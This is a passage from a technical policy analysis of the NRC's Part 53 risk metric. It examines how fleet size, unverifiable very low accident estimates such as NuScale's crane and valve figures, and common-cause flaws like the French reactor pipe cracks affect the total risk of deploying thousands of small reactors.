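The Breakthrough Institute also objected to the vagueness, but on behalf of developers. The NRC's own metrics had taken years of research, consultation and several layers of approval, and the institute thought it unrealistic to expect a company to do the same in one licence application. It predicted that companies would fall back on the QHOs, which the Commission had just removed. It also warned that the NRC could hold similar applicants to different standards, which could make the rule legally arbitrary.

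The institute wanted any metric to be consistent with the level of risk that Congress had written into the Clean Air Act for toxic pollutants. Under that act, the Environmental Protection Agency generally treats a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000, for the most exposed person, as the upper end of what is acceptable. The NRC's cancer limit comes to a little more than that over 70 years:

70 × 2×10⁻⁶ = 1.4×10⁻⁴

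The NRC's figure is also an average for everyone within ten miles, so the most exposed neighbour could face a higher risk. The Clean Air Act standard would therefore have been somewhat stricter than the QHOs. The NRC replied that the act did not change its authority to set its own safety standards.

The institute was not satisfied with the final rule. In *Part 53*, it argues that most applicants will choose established benchmarks to reduce their regulatory risk, which creates "an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one". The NRC denies that the QHOs will become a requirement in practice, citing applicants' freedom to propose alternatives and the guidance it is writing. Yet the NRC's best-known numerical benchmarks, CDF, LERF and the totals in NEI 18-04, all trace back to the QHOs. A company that wants a quick decision has good reason to pick one of these, so the institute's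 prediction is probably right for the first few applications.

### Whether the metric belongs in the rule

The Nuclear Energy Institute and the United States Nuclear Industry Council, another trade association, wanted the NRC to move the metric out of the rule and into guidance. The institute expected that some builders of water-cooled reactors might keep CDF and LERF, others might use NEI 18-04, and microreactor companies might prefer a limit on the consequences of one very severe accident. It noted that several microreactor designs were expected to have no credible accident that could give anyone outside the site more than 100 rem, roughly the dose at which prompt deaths begin. A limit on prompt deaths would be unnecessary for those designs.

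It also suggested a simple dose formula. The NRC's summary of it is terse, but the idea seems to be to take the dose from an accident in which the safety equipment works, count it as if it happened once a year, and add the dose from the maximum credible accident multiplied by 10⁻⁴. With illustrative doses of 0.001 rem and 10 rem, the sum is

0.001 + (10 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.002 rem per year

Under the linear model, this adds a cancer risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, half the NRC's limit. The frequencies are conventions, so the applicant would not have to estimate how often either accident happens. That would save much analysis, but nobody could use the result to predict how many accidents a fleet would have.

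The NRC agreed that the rule should leave room for approaches like these, as long as they involve a systematic evaluation of risk. It refused to move the requirement into guidance because that would remove "a foundational element of the regulatory framework". It also rejected the Nuclear Energy Institute's alternative wording, under which applicants would have evaluated "residual risk" within an "integrated safety assessment" without needing a metric. The NRC called the idea of such an assessment ill-defined.

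The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted to keep the metric as one of several requirements and to record approved metrics in guides and published reports that later applicants could use. It found that the word "risk" worried people, who thought it meant that only numerical evaluations would count. The alliance, the Breakthrough Institute and a third commenter asked the NRC to rename the metric a "comprehensive safety metric". The alliance hoped that qualitative evaluations could then support the same finding of adequate protection. The NRC kept the original name, saying that the alternative could blur the distinction between methods based on risk and methods based on fixed assumptions.

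A qualitative metric would suit some very simple reactors. If a core cannot under any conditions get hot enough to release its fuel's radioactive contents, it matters little whether its estimated risk is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹. But a regulator cannot multiply a qualitative finding by the number of reactors to estimate their total risk, and if the finding is wrong, it is hard to say by how much.

Few commenters defended the QHOs as a legal requirement. One wanted them in the rule because they put human health above gains in efficiency, and another asked for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. Hybrid Power Technologies called the metric a "back-door" attempt to restore the QHOs after the Commission had removed them, and asked the NRC to delete all of section 53.220. The NRC told all sides much the same thing, that applicants may use the QHOs but do not have to.

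Two other commenters questioned where the risk performance objectives had come from, since in 2024 the Commission had asked only for a metric. This objection is weak because the Commission wanted applicants to demonstrate that a design "meets" its metric, which requires a value to meet.

Hybrid Power Technologies proposed that the NRC attach a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year to the 25 rem reference dose for design-basis accidents. On the linear model, a neighbour with that annual chance of receiving 25 rem would bear an added cancer risk of 1.25×10⁻⁶ a year, a little below the health limit. The NRC declined because it defines these accidents by pessimistic assumptions, not by frequency. Others thought 25 rem was too high and proposed 5 or 10 rem. The NRC replied that the figure was a design tool and not an acceptable dose for the public.

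### What the rule does about the number of reactors

In the comments on the risk metric that the NRC summarised, nobody asked for a limit on the combined risk of plants at different sites, and the NRC did not discuss one in its replies. The duty in section 53.220 applies to "each commercial nuclear plant". Modules within one plant count together, and Campbell writes that the risk assessment should cover effects involving several modules. But the section does not require anyone to add up the risks of separately licensed plants, even if they are next to each other.

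The NRC did consider companies that want to build the same plant many times, and Section 53.1470 covers licences for plants of identical design at several sites. In 2024 the Commission told the staff to ask the public how to make this provision more flexible, including how to treat applications that were not quite identical, whether companies could submit them at different times, and who would decide that one review was enough for all of them. The Breakthrough Institute lists support for common designs and staggered applications among the final rule's improvements. All of this concerns the speed and cost of licensing, and the thousandth plant can still have the same risk objective as the first.

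The rule addresses harm to society as a whole mainly in the choice of sites. Under certain conditions, an applicant may justify a site in a more populated area by comparing the risks to society with the benefits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a similar option for reactors licensed under the older rules and said it would develop guidance for the assessments. The assessments could include how many people live near a plant, which the QHOs leave out. But each assessment covers only one site, so a hundred applicants could each show that the benefits of a plant in a city outweigh the risks without anyone having to consider the hundred plants together.

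#### Proposing a metric for a fleet

The wording of section 53.220 may leave room for a developer to volunteer a stricter target based on its own fleet. A manufacturer planning 1,000 units could propose a target of less than one large release in 1,000 years across the whole fleet, which would limit each unit to 10⁻⁶ a year. This target would bind only the company that proposed it, while competitors could choose looser ones. If the company then sold 2,000 units, each would have to meet 5×10⁻⁷, including the 1,000 already built to meet 10⁻⁶. A developer is unlikely to accept these terms unless the NRC imposes them on everyone.

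The freedom to choose a metric also makes the fleet's total risk harder to track. The table shows what one could calculate about 1,000 plants that each only just met a given objective.

| Metric | Objective for each plant | Total for 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|
| CDF | 10⁻⁴ per year | 0.1 core damage accidents a year |
| LERF | 10⁻⁵ per year | 0.01 large early releases a year |
| Average cancer risk within ten miles | 2×10⁻⁶ per year | 20 deaths a year, if 10,000 people live within ten miles of each plant |
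| Dose from one very severe accident | 1 rem | No estimate possible, because the objective contains no frequency |

These totals are in different units, so a regulator could not add them up if developers chose different metrics. The NRC could solve this, without limiting the fleet, by also asking every applicant to report one common figure, such as the frequency of accidents that would require an evacuation. Some applicants would object that this would require the PRA they had hoped to avoid.

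#### Changing the standard later

The NRC would have limited power to require safer reactors after a fleet had grown. Executive Order 14300 directed it to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction has begun, and its July proposal includes them for plants under Parts 52 and 53. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, expected the Commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Developers have good reason to want this protection because redesigning a plant during construction is expensive, but the thresholds would also make it harder to tighten the safety target as a fleet grows.

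The same proposal would extend manufacturing licences under Part 52 to 40 years. A factory that built 100 reactors a year for that long would produce 4,000 under one approval. Because the initial approval would be so hard to revise, the argument for estimating fleet size in advance is stronger.

A fleet limit in Part 53 alone would not cover the whole fleet. The rule is optional, and in 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance said that nearly all new applicants dealing with the NRC were using Parts 50 and 52. For the rapid deployment of many small reactors, the NRC proposed Part 57 instead of using Part 53, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. "The name of the game right now is optionality," Nieh told reporters in July. Developers could therefore avoid a fleet limit in one set of rules by applying under another.

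A limit on the whole fleet would therefore have to apply under every licensing route. The 1986 safety goal policy statement is the obvious place for one, because its goals apply to nuclear plants whichever rule they are licensed under. The Commission could also add the limit there without making it a condition of any single licence, which would avoid Caputo's objection to testing individual plants against the goals.

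## Whether very low accident estimates can be believed

The size of the fleet would hardly matter if small reactors were as safe as some of their designers calculate. At a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year, 10,000 reactors would average one core damage accident in 100,000 years, well within any limit a country might set. Some published estimates are that low, but they come from models of reactors that had never run. The case for ignoring fleet size therefore depends on how far anyone can trust those models.

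### How NuScale reaches its figures

NuScale is a good test case because the NRC evaluated two versions of its design, in 2020 and 2025. Each module is a reactor inside a steel containment vessel, and several modules stand in one large pool. The reactor needs no coolant pumps because hot water rises from the core, gives up its heat and sinks back.

After a shutdown, the remaining heat can pass into the pool without electricity, normally through condensers on the outside of the containment vessel. If the condensers fail, emergency valves release steam from the reactor into the containment vessel, where it condenses on the cold wall and flows back to the core. Wahlgren (2014), in *Developing a Low Power/Shutdown PRA for a Small Modular Reactor*, wrote for NuScale that the pool can cool the modules for 30 days, after which air alone can cool them indefinitely.

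At nearly every existing American plant, a loss of all AC power is an important cause of core damage in the risk assessment. A NuScale module can do without that power, so core damage requires a longer chain of failures. One chain from NuScale's assessment starts when a fault shuts the reactor down and also disables the backup water supplies, which the company expects 0.016 times a year. In half of these cases a safety valve opens to relieve pressure, and it sticks open 7.3 times in 10,000. Water then escapes into the containment vessel, and the two valves that should return it to the core both fail to open 2.5 times in a million:

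0.016 × 0.5 × 7.3×10⁻⁴ × 2.5×10⁻⁶ = 1.5×10⁻¹¹ per year

The table gives the totals for each kind of hazard from the January 2020 version of NuScale Power's *NuScale Standard Plant Design Certification Application*. The NRC evaluated a revision from July 2020.

| Hazard | CDF per module-year | LRF per module-year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures and human errors | 3.0×10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3×10⁻¹¹ |
| Fires inside the plant | 9.7×10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3×10⁻¹¹ |
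| Floods inside the plant | 6.1×10⁻¹¹ | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| External floods | 8.7×10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9×10⁻¹⁴ |
| Hurricanes and tornadoes | 8.2×10⁻¹⁰ | about 6×10⁻¹⁴ |
| Dropping a module during refuelling | 8.8×10⁻⁸ | no large release |
| Earthquakes | no estimate | no estimate |

The hazards that have estimates add up to a core damage frequency of about 9×10⁻⁸ per module per year, roughly a thousandth of the usual target. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 modules would average one core damage accident every 1,100 years. The large release frequency is lower, at 7×10⁻¹¹, but NuScale counts a release as large only if someone at the site boundary would receive 200 rem within four days. That is 200 times the limit in the proposed Part 57.

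### The crane

Almost all of the estimated core damage frequency comes from moving modules by crane for refueling. Workers lift each module with the core still inside and carry it across the pool. NuScale assumes that a module that falls on its side will suffer core damage, because the water inside may no longer cover the fuel. The pool would trap most of the radioactive material that escaped.

Wahlgren's paper describes how NuScale first estimated the chance of a crane failure. An NRC survey had found nine failures, six slips and three drops, in about 54,000 very heavy lifts at American nuclear plants between 1980 and 2002, a rate of 1.7×10⁻⁴ per lift. But most of these failures involved ordinary cranes, and NuScale planned to use one that can hold its load after any single part fails. Wahlgren therefore used engineering judgement to weight each failure by its relevance. A slip counted half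 as much as a drop, a mechanical or rigging failure a tenth as much as a human error, and a failure of an ordinary crane a tenth as much as one of the planned type. The weighted total was 0.78 failures, which lowered the estimate to 1.4×10⁻⁵ per lift.

One slip at an Arkansas plant in 1993 accounts for 0.5 of the 0.78. If a slip counted a tenth as much as a drop instead of half, the estimate would fall by another factor of three. A different correction would raise the estimate, because the method gives less weight to failures of ordinary cranes but still includes their lifts in the 54,000 it divides by. If only a quarter of the lifts used the safer type of crane, the three failures of that type alone, with the same weights, would give an estimate of 4.4×10⁻⁵.

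By 2020 NuScale had replaced this estimate with a model of the crane and its safety devices, and the figure had fallen to 10⁻⁷ per lift. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* of the 2020 design compares it with two published figures, 5×10⁻⁶ from a 2004 Electric Power Research Institute study of spent fuel casks and 5×10⁻⁵ for very heavy loads from the NRC's crane survey. The table scales NuScale's result to each figure.

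| Source of the drop probability | Drops per lift | CDF from drops, per module-year | Core damage accidents from drops in a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale | 10⁻⁷ | 8.8×10⁻⁸ | one in 1,100 years |
| Electric Power Research Institute | 5×10⁻⁶ | 4.4×10⁻⁶ | one in 23 years |
| NRC crane survey | 5×10⁻⁵ | 4.4×10⁻⁵ | one in 2.3 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since rigging failures caused the drops in the survey's estimate and NuScale uses a purpose-built lifting device instead of temporary rigging. The NRC staff accepted the crane analysis and found that the design would meet the 10⁻⁴ target with either NuScale's figure or the institute's. That conclusion is sound for one module, but a fleet of 10,000 with a budget of one accident per century would stay within its budget with one of these figures and exceed it fourfold with the other.

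NuScale later gave the crane a digital control system that automates its movements and stops it if something goes wrong. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* of the 2025 design, module drops account for just over 34% of the core damage frequency, and the staff put the total at about 10⁻⁷ a year or less. Operator errors dominated the 2020 estimate of the drop probability, but they are negligible in the 2025 design, where the main causes are broken gearboxes and wire ropes. The improvement may well be real, but it depends on software that had never been used to move a module.

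### What the models leave out

GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 is a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor. In GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.6* (2025), written for British regulators, the company separates three kinds of uncertainty in a risk assessment:

- Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers, such as how often a valve sticks.
- Model uncertainty is doubt about the assumptions that connect them, such as how much pressure a containment can stand.
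- Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysts have thought of every accident.

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest kind to quantify. Analysts repeat the calculation many times on a computer with different inputs and report the range of results. GE Hitachi's software adds up the frequencies of accident sequences as rare as 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or once in about 70,000 times the age of the universe. Yet the company relied on expert judgement for much of its analysis of what happens after core damage, and had not yet calculated how its containment would perform.

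The BWRX-300's goals are a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year and a large release frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year. GE Hitachi expects to meet both goals with margin. A fleet of 10,000 reactors that only just met the goals would average one core damage accident every century and one large release every 1,000 years.

The NRC staff made the same criticism of NuScale's figures in 2020 and 2025. The company's uncertainty ranges covered parameters but not models, so the true uncertainty could be larger. The staff also noted that NuScale had no operating experience, finished control room or written emergency procedures. But they attributed the low estimate to a deliberate effort to remove the main causes of core damage in earlier reactors, and thought the design would meet the NRC's targets even with greater uncertainty.

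#### New components

The emergency valves are the most important of the untried parts. In about 90% of the core damage sequences that the NRC staff examined in 2025, some of these valves fail to open. NuScale had no record of such valves in service, so for its 2020 estimate it used data on boiling-water reactor safety valves and ordinary solenoid valves. Other inputs were judgements. For example, the company assumed a valve that failed to open on command would still have a 90% chance of opening by itself once the pressure had fallen.

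As a test, NuScale raised the probability that safety components would fail from a shared cause to 0.002, and the core damage frequency stayed within the NRC's target. But in the chain of failures above, replacing 2.5×10⁻⁶ with 0.002 gives a frequency of 1.2×10⁻⁸ a year, 40 times NuScale's estimate for all equipment failures and human errors together.

#### Accidents nobody listed

An omission matters more when the estimate is low. An overlooked accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year would add 0.2% to the total at an existing American plant with a core damage frequency of 5×10⁻⁵ a year, but would more than double the total at a NuScale module.

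The NRC staff found one small gap in the 2020 model, which left out failures of a device that stops the emergency valves from opening at the wrong time. They accepted the omission because the valves' reliability was already so uncertain. The 2025 model includes the device.

A more serious possibility involved boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. During long periods of emergency cooling, water boils in the core and leaves its boron behind. The steam condenses into almost pure water, which collects elsewhere in the module. If that water then rushed into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

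The staff observed that NuScale's estimate was so low that an accident of this kind would probably dominate the risk if it could damage the core. NuScale's design includes holes inside the reactor that keep the water mixed, and the staff independently calculated what would happen if operators refilled the module too quickly. They found that the pure water would take about 77 seconds to add enough reactivity to matter, while the fuel passes its heat to the water in 5 to 7 seconds, so the reaction would slow down before it damaged the fuel. The analysis was careful, but it covers only an accident that someone had already identified.

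NuScale's total leaves out earthquakes because their risk depends on the site, and the design had no site. The company instead calculated how strong an earthquake the plant could withstand. It had 95% confidence that the chance of failure was below 5% at a ground acceleration of 0.88g. If stronger shaking struck a particular site once in a million years and damaged the core one time in ten, it would add 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency, more than all the other hazards combined. NuScale also assumed that any structural collapse would cause a large release. On that assumption, the large release frequency at this site would be about 1,500 times the published total.

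#### Builders and managers

A design-stage model describes the plant as drawn, which may differ from the plant as built and run. In 1981 the owner of Diablo Canyon in California discovered that engineers had mixed up the diagrams of its two mirror-image reactors when analysing earthquake supports. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone the inspection that found the damage. Neither problem led to an accident, but valve and pump failure rates would not have predicted either one.

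Whoever builds a NuScale plant will have to check the model's assumptions against the real plant. That should catch errors like the one at Diablo Canyon, unless the people checking make the same mistake as the builders. A company's behaviour twenty years later is much harder to quantify, especially for microreactors, which may be owned by mining or data centre companies with no nuclear experience.

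### What accident-free operation can prove

Operating experience could in principle settle the matter. If a design's true accident frequency is f, the chance of no accident in T reactor-years is exp(−f × T). When this chance is 5%, f × T is about 3. So if reactors run for T reactor-years without an accident, one can say with 95% confidence that

f < 3 ÷ T

A thousand units that run for ten years without an accident show only that the accident frequency is below 3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is three times the usual target for core damage. Demonstrating a frequency below 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident, or 10,000 units running for 3,000 years.

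Building more units does not help a regulator who cares about the whole fleet. If N reactors run for Y years without an accident, T is N × Y, and the bound on the fleet's total becomes

N × f < 3 ÷ Y

Ten accident-free years show that a fleet averages fewer than 0.3 accidents a year, whether it has a hundred reactors or ten thousand. Confirming that a fleet of any size meets a limit of one accident per century would take 300 accident-free years.

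Failure estimates for components can be checked sooner than accident estimates for whole reactors, because there are more components and they fail more often. NuScale's 2020 design has five emergency valves in each module, and the company estimated that the main part of each fails 5.9 times in 100,000 attempts. If owners tested every valve at each refuelling, every two years, 1,000 modules would supply 2,500 tests a year, and about 20 years without a failure would confirm the figure. Shared failures are harder to check, because the same 1,000 modules would supply only 500 tests a year of the pair of valves that returns water to the core. Directly confirming that both fail together only 2.5 times in a million attempts would take about 2,400 years.

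Near misses can also reveal that an estimate is too low, long before an accident does. In the NRC's crane survey, slips were twice as common as drops, and a regulator that investigated each slip would learn about drops without waiting for one. But near misses cannot show that the list of possible accidents is complete.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A regulator that has to decide before the evidence arrives can include the chance of a mistake in the estimate. Suppose a risk assessment gives 10⁻⁹ a year, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is 10⁻⁴. The average of the two possibilities is

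(0.99 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The regulator should plan for an accident frequency of about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the calculated figure of 10⁻⁹. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake in the calculation, so it would still be about 10⁻⁶ if the designer improved the calculated figure to 10⁻¹². The allowance for a mistake would fall to 10⁻⁹ only if the chance of so large a mistake were one in 100,000, and few engineers would claim that much confidence in a model of a reactor that has never been run.

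The 1% chance of a mistake is only an illustration, and a designer could fairly ask where it comes from. At 0.1%, the allowance would be 10⁻⁷. It would also be ten times smaller if a mistake raised the true figure only to 10⁻⁵. But a regulator that uses the published figure unchanged is in effect assuming that the chance of a mistake is zero, which is harder to defend than 1% or 0.1%.

Accident-free operation reduces the doubt, but slowly at first. If 100 units run for ten years without an accident, the 1% doubt falls only to 0.9%, because even reactors with an accident frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year would probably get through 1,000 reactor-years without one. If 10,000 units run for five years without an accident, the doubt falls below 0.01%. But if the accident frequency is really 10⁻⁴, those 10,000 units would have about five accidents over those five years.

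### The historical record

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated that core melts would occur at a rate of 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so that rate would have produced 0.7 core melts on average. The actual number depends on what one counts, and Cochran's list of damaged reactors is the broadest count in the table.

| What the count includes | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
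|---|---|---|
| Every reactor in Cochran's count | 11 | 8×10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with the three Fukushima reactors as one accident | 9 | 6×10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 1.4×10⁻⁴ |

The figure in the first row is 15 times the study's estimate, but the comparison is unfair because the row includes minor fuel damage and unusual early reactors, such as the gas-cooled units at Saint-Laurent, a type that France no longer runs. The study analysed American water-cooled plants, so its estimate did not cover Chernobyl, a Soviet graphite reactor, either. Excluding these cases leaves two accidents. If the study's rate had been right for all the world's reactors, the chance of at least two accidents would have been about one in six. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, but does not prove it. The American record,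 with only one accident, is even less conclusive.

Designers reply that the accident record of old plants is a poor guide to the safety of new ones. At Fukushima, the tsunami cut off the electricity that the cooling systems needed. A NuScale module can be cooled without electricity and already sits in its emergency water supply. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. In NuScale's analysis, if operators fail at every action in the model, the core damage frequency from equipment failures and human errors rises about a hundredfold, but only to about 3×10⁻⁸. Applying the historical rate of 10⁻⁴ or more to such a design would ignore these improvements.

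The reply is strongest for accidents that designers have studied. NuScale's model of operator errors during an accident includes only failures to take a helpful step, such as starting a pump. It does not include harmful actions like the one operators took at Three Mile Island. Fukushima's owner calculated in 2008 that a tsunami about as high as the 2011 wave could reach the plant, but did not protect against it. New designs remove many of the old ways of failing, but their analysts may still overlook new ones, and their owners may still fail to act on a warning. The accident record is therefore more useful for deciding how much to allow for model error than for predicting how often a new reactor will melt.

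### Tightening a target on paper

A country that expects 10,000 reactors and accepts one core damage accident per century would set the target for each reactor at 10⁻⁶ per year. By NuScale's own figures, its 2020 design meets that target unchanged and would narrowly meet a target of 10⁻⁷. With the Electric Power Research Institute's figure for dropped loads, it would miss both. The result depends on one disputed input, and the stricter the target, the more a developer gains from choosing a favourable value.

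A regulator could limit its reliance on very low estimates by setting a floor. For example, it could assume an accident frequency of at least 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year for every new design, whatever the risk assessment gives, until testing and experience justified a lower figure. At that frequency, 10,000 reactors would reach the limit of one accident per century. If the country wanted more reactors or fewer accidents, requiring applicants to show 10⁻⁸ would not help, because the regulator would still assume 10⁻⁶. It would have to reduce the chance of a serious mistake. It could pay for independent calculations, as the NRC did for the boron problem, or require outside experts to review the whole risk assessment. The NRC does not require such a review at the design stage, and NuScale assessed its own work for the 2025 design.

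Stricter targets still have some use because they push designers to look for the weakest part of a plant. NuScale's risk assessment identified the crane as that part. The NRC then required load tests and inspections of the lifting equipment, and the company redesigned the controls. Those changes probably made the plant safer, even if nobody can say whether the probability of the crane dropping its load is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶.

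Limits on consequences are easier to check than frequencies this low. NuScale's claim that a dropped module would release little radioactive material depends partly on its assumption that the pool water would trap all but one part in 500 of the iodine, which engineers can test in a tank. But confirming from experience that the crane drops a module only once in ten million lifts would take 30 million lifts without a drop.

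## Shared flaws across identical reactors

A design mistake matters more when a thousand reactors share the design, because every unit has the mistake from the day it starts operating. If the reactors were all different, most mistakes would affect only one of them. Dividing a fleet accident budget by the number of reactors gives the right average in both cases, but it does not show how much worse the outcome can be when the reactors are identical.

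### What the average hides

Suppose a country has 1,000 identical units, each with a calculated core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the design has a hidden flaw that raises the frequency to 10⁻³ in every unit. The average frequency per unit is

(0.99 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.01 × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1×10⁻⁵ per year

The fleet averages 0.011 accidents a year, or roughly one per century, but the actual rate depends on whether the design has the flaw. If the design is sound, the country can expect one accident in 1,000 years. If the flaw is real, it can expect one a year until someone finds the flaw and the owners stop their reactors.

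The table compares this fleet with one in which each reactor has its own separate 1% chance of a flaw.

| Over ten years | Separate flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of accidents | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Chance of at least one accident | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of three or more accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |

The possibility of a shared flaw makes a first accident less likely, because there is a 99% chance that no reactor has the flaw. But it makes a series of accidents about fifty times more likely. A stricter target for each unit would hardly help, because nearly all of the average accident rate comes from the possible flaw.

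### The cracks in French reactors

France is the best place to look for such flaws, because EDF runs all of the country's power reactors and built them to a few standard designs. ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, says this uniformity gives it and EDF extensive experience with the reactors, but also means that a flaw in design, manufacturing or maintenance could affect all of them.

At the end of 2021, EDF told the regulator, then called ASN, that it had found cracks in pipes at the Civaux 1 reactor. The pipes were part of the safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water to the core. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and hot water slowly crack a vulnerable metal. Engineers had not expected it there because they considered the pipes' stainless steel resistant. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), an ASN official's briefing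 to the NRC, called the discovery accidental because the inspectors were looking for a different kind of damage.

Civaux 1 is one of four N4 reactors. EDF found similar defects in the other three, according to its *Universal Registration Document 2022*, and shut all four. It also found cracks at Penly 1, which belongs to another type, P'4. ASN reported that EDF eventually shut about fifteen reactors or extended their planned outages. EDF identified the N4 and P'4 reactors, 16 of France's 56, as the most susceptible. The cracks caused only part of the record outages of 2022, because EDF was also refurbishing old plants and catching up on maintenance postponed during the pandemic.

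Damage varied a good deal between reactors of the same type. Tests at Cattenom 4, a P'4 reactor, found no stress corrosion in 2022. By February 2024, EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. Most were less than 6 millimetres deep, in pipes with walls 20 to 25 millimetres thick, but one at Penly 1 was 23 millimetres deep. Simon estimated that a crack could threaten a pipe once it was about 5 to 7 millimetres deep. All the cracks at least 6 millimetres deep were in welds that workers had repaired during construction, although many other repaired welds had no cracks.

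No pipe broke, but ASN warned that the cracked pipes could have ruptured under major mechanical stress. An earthquake could have put that stress on several pipes at once.

France was fortunate that its fleet was not completely uniform. EDF concluded that the shape of the pipes was one of the main causes, and the other 40 reactors were less susceptible. Even so, inspectors are still finding cracks. They had found more than 80 significant ones by the end of 2025, though ASNR considers the situation under control. Nuclear Engineering International reported signs of stress corrosion at Civaux 2, in pipes that EDF had already repaired.

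### Several reactors on one site

Reactors on the same site can also fail together because of their shared location. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami led to three core melts within about four days. If each reactor had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and they failed independently, the chance of all three melting in a given week would have been about 7×10⁻¹⁸. Two other reactors on the site, Units 5 and 6, avoided core damage partly because one air-cooled generator kept working after the flood disabled the rest of the emergency power supply.

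In a 2019 analysis, NuScale Power tried to estimate this kind of dependence for twelve modules in one pool. The company took each chain of failures that could damage one module and estimated how likely each step was to affect at least one other module.

| Step in the chain | Chance that it affects another module |
|---|---|
| The plant loses its grid connection | 100% |
| Equipment that the modules share fails | 100% |
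| Several similar parts fail from one cause | 30% |
| A single part fails | 10% |
| A pipe breaks | 1% |

If the plant loses its grid connection and a module's emergency valves then fail from a single cause, the chance that another module suffers the same accident is 1 × 0.3, or 30%. If the accident starts with a pipe break instead, the chance is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. For all accidents that start with equipment failures or human errors, NuScale estimated that two or more modules would suffer core damage 4.1×10⁻¹¹ times a year, compared with 3.0×10⁻¹⁰ for one module. So if one module's core is damaged, there is about a 14% chance that another's is too.

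NuScale based the most important factors on engineering judgement. It tested the effect of the modules' own equipment being less likely to fail together, but published no test of it being more likely to. With every factor at 100%, accidents affecting several modules would be about seven times more frequent, which is roughly the accident frequency for one module. The NRC staff found the approach reasonable in 2020, but noted that the results "contain large uncertainty".

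NuScale did not calculate how often earthquakes would damage several modules. The NRC staff pointed out that if the building failed and the pool water was lost, several cores could melt and their containments could fail. The staff accepted the design because the pool's walls and floor have a large safety margin against earthquakes.

The reactors' small size would at least limit the consequences of a shared flaw. NuScale says one module could release about 5% as much radioactive material as a 1,000-megawatt reactor, so accidents in twelve modules at once could release about 60% as much as one accident at a large plant.

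This method cannot reveal a hidden flaw like the one in the worked example, because it starts from the calculated frequency for one module. If a design defect makes that figure wrong, it is wrong for all twelve modules. The analysis also covers only one pool. Wishart and colleagues define multi-unit risk as the risk of accidents in several reactors at the same location, which leaves out identical reactors hundreds of miles apart.

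### Safety valves that fail together

Engineers usually protect a reactor against a failed part by installing a second one. This works much less well if the same fault can disable both. Mamenta (2026), in *Comparative Reliability Analysis of Passive and Active Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, calculated the effect for the vent valves that help to cool a NuScale module in an emergency. The system has two sets of valves, and each set fails to open about 1.4 times in 1,000. Mamenta assumed that 10% of these failures have a shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect, that disables both sets:

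Shared cause: 0.10 × 0.0014 = 1.4×10⁻⁴

Separate causes: (0.90 × 0.0014)² = 1.6×10⁻⁶

Shared causes therefore account for 98.9% of the total. That share depends on the assumed 10%, a generic industry figure rather than a measurement of these valves. But if only 1% of failures had a shared cause, shared causes would still account for 88% of the total. A third set of identical valves would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too. A valve of a different design from a different factory would help more.

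Mamenta's total, 1.42×10⁻⁴, is nearly sixty times NuScale's estimate for a related pair of valves, which return water to the core. The model leaves out the condensers that normally cool a module before it needs its emergency valves, which probably overstates the danger, but it also leaves out fires, floods and earthquakes, which would add to the risk. For the BWRX-300, Mamenta attributed 48% of failures of the emergency cooling system to a pool of water that both halves of the system share, and 36% to other shared causes in its condensers.

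### Factories, software and remote control rooms

Mamenta's calculation covers one reactor. If the shared cause is a bad batch of springs, the same defect could be in hundreds of reactors.

Factory production should reduce random defects, since workers repeat the same job under controlled conditions. But a mistake in the process affects every unit made until someone notices it. The number of affected units is the production rate multiplied by the time it takes to find the defect. Radiant's Kaleidos runs for up to five years before it goes back to the company, and its return may be the first chance to examine a used reactor closely. A factory making 100 reactors a year would have delivered 500 in five years.

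Good records would make such a defect easier to contain. After the French cracks, a group of European regulators recommended that manufacturers record all welding details, including repairs, and that owners keep the records for as long as the plant runs. If a manufacturer knew which welder or batch of steel caused the defect, owners might have to stop 40 reactors instead of 500.

Reactors can also share a flaw because their designers used the same software. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors at four sites to shut down because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate how well the reactors' pipes would withstand earthquakes.

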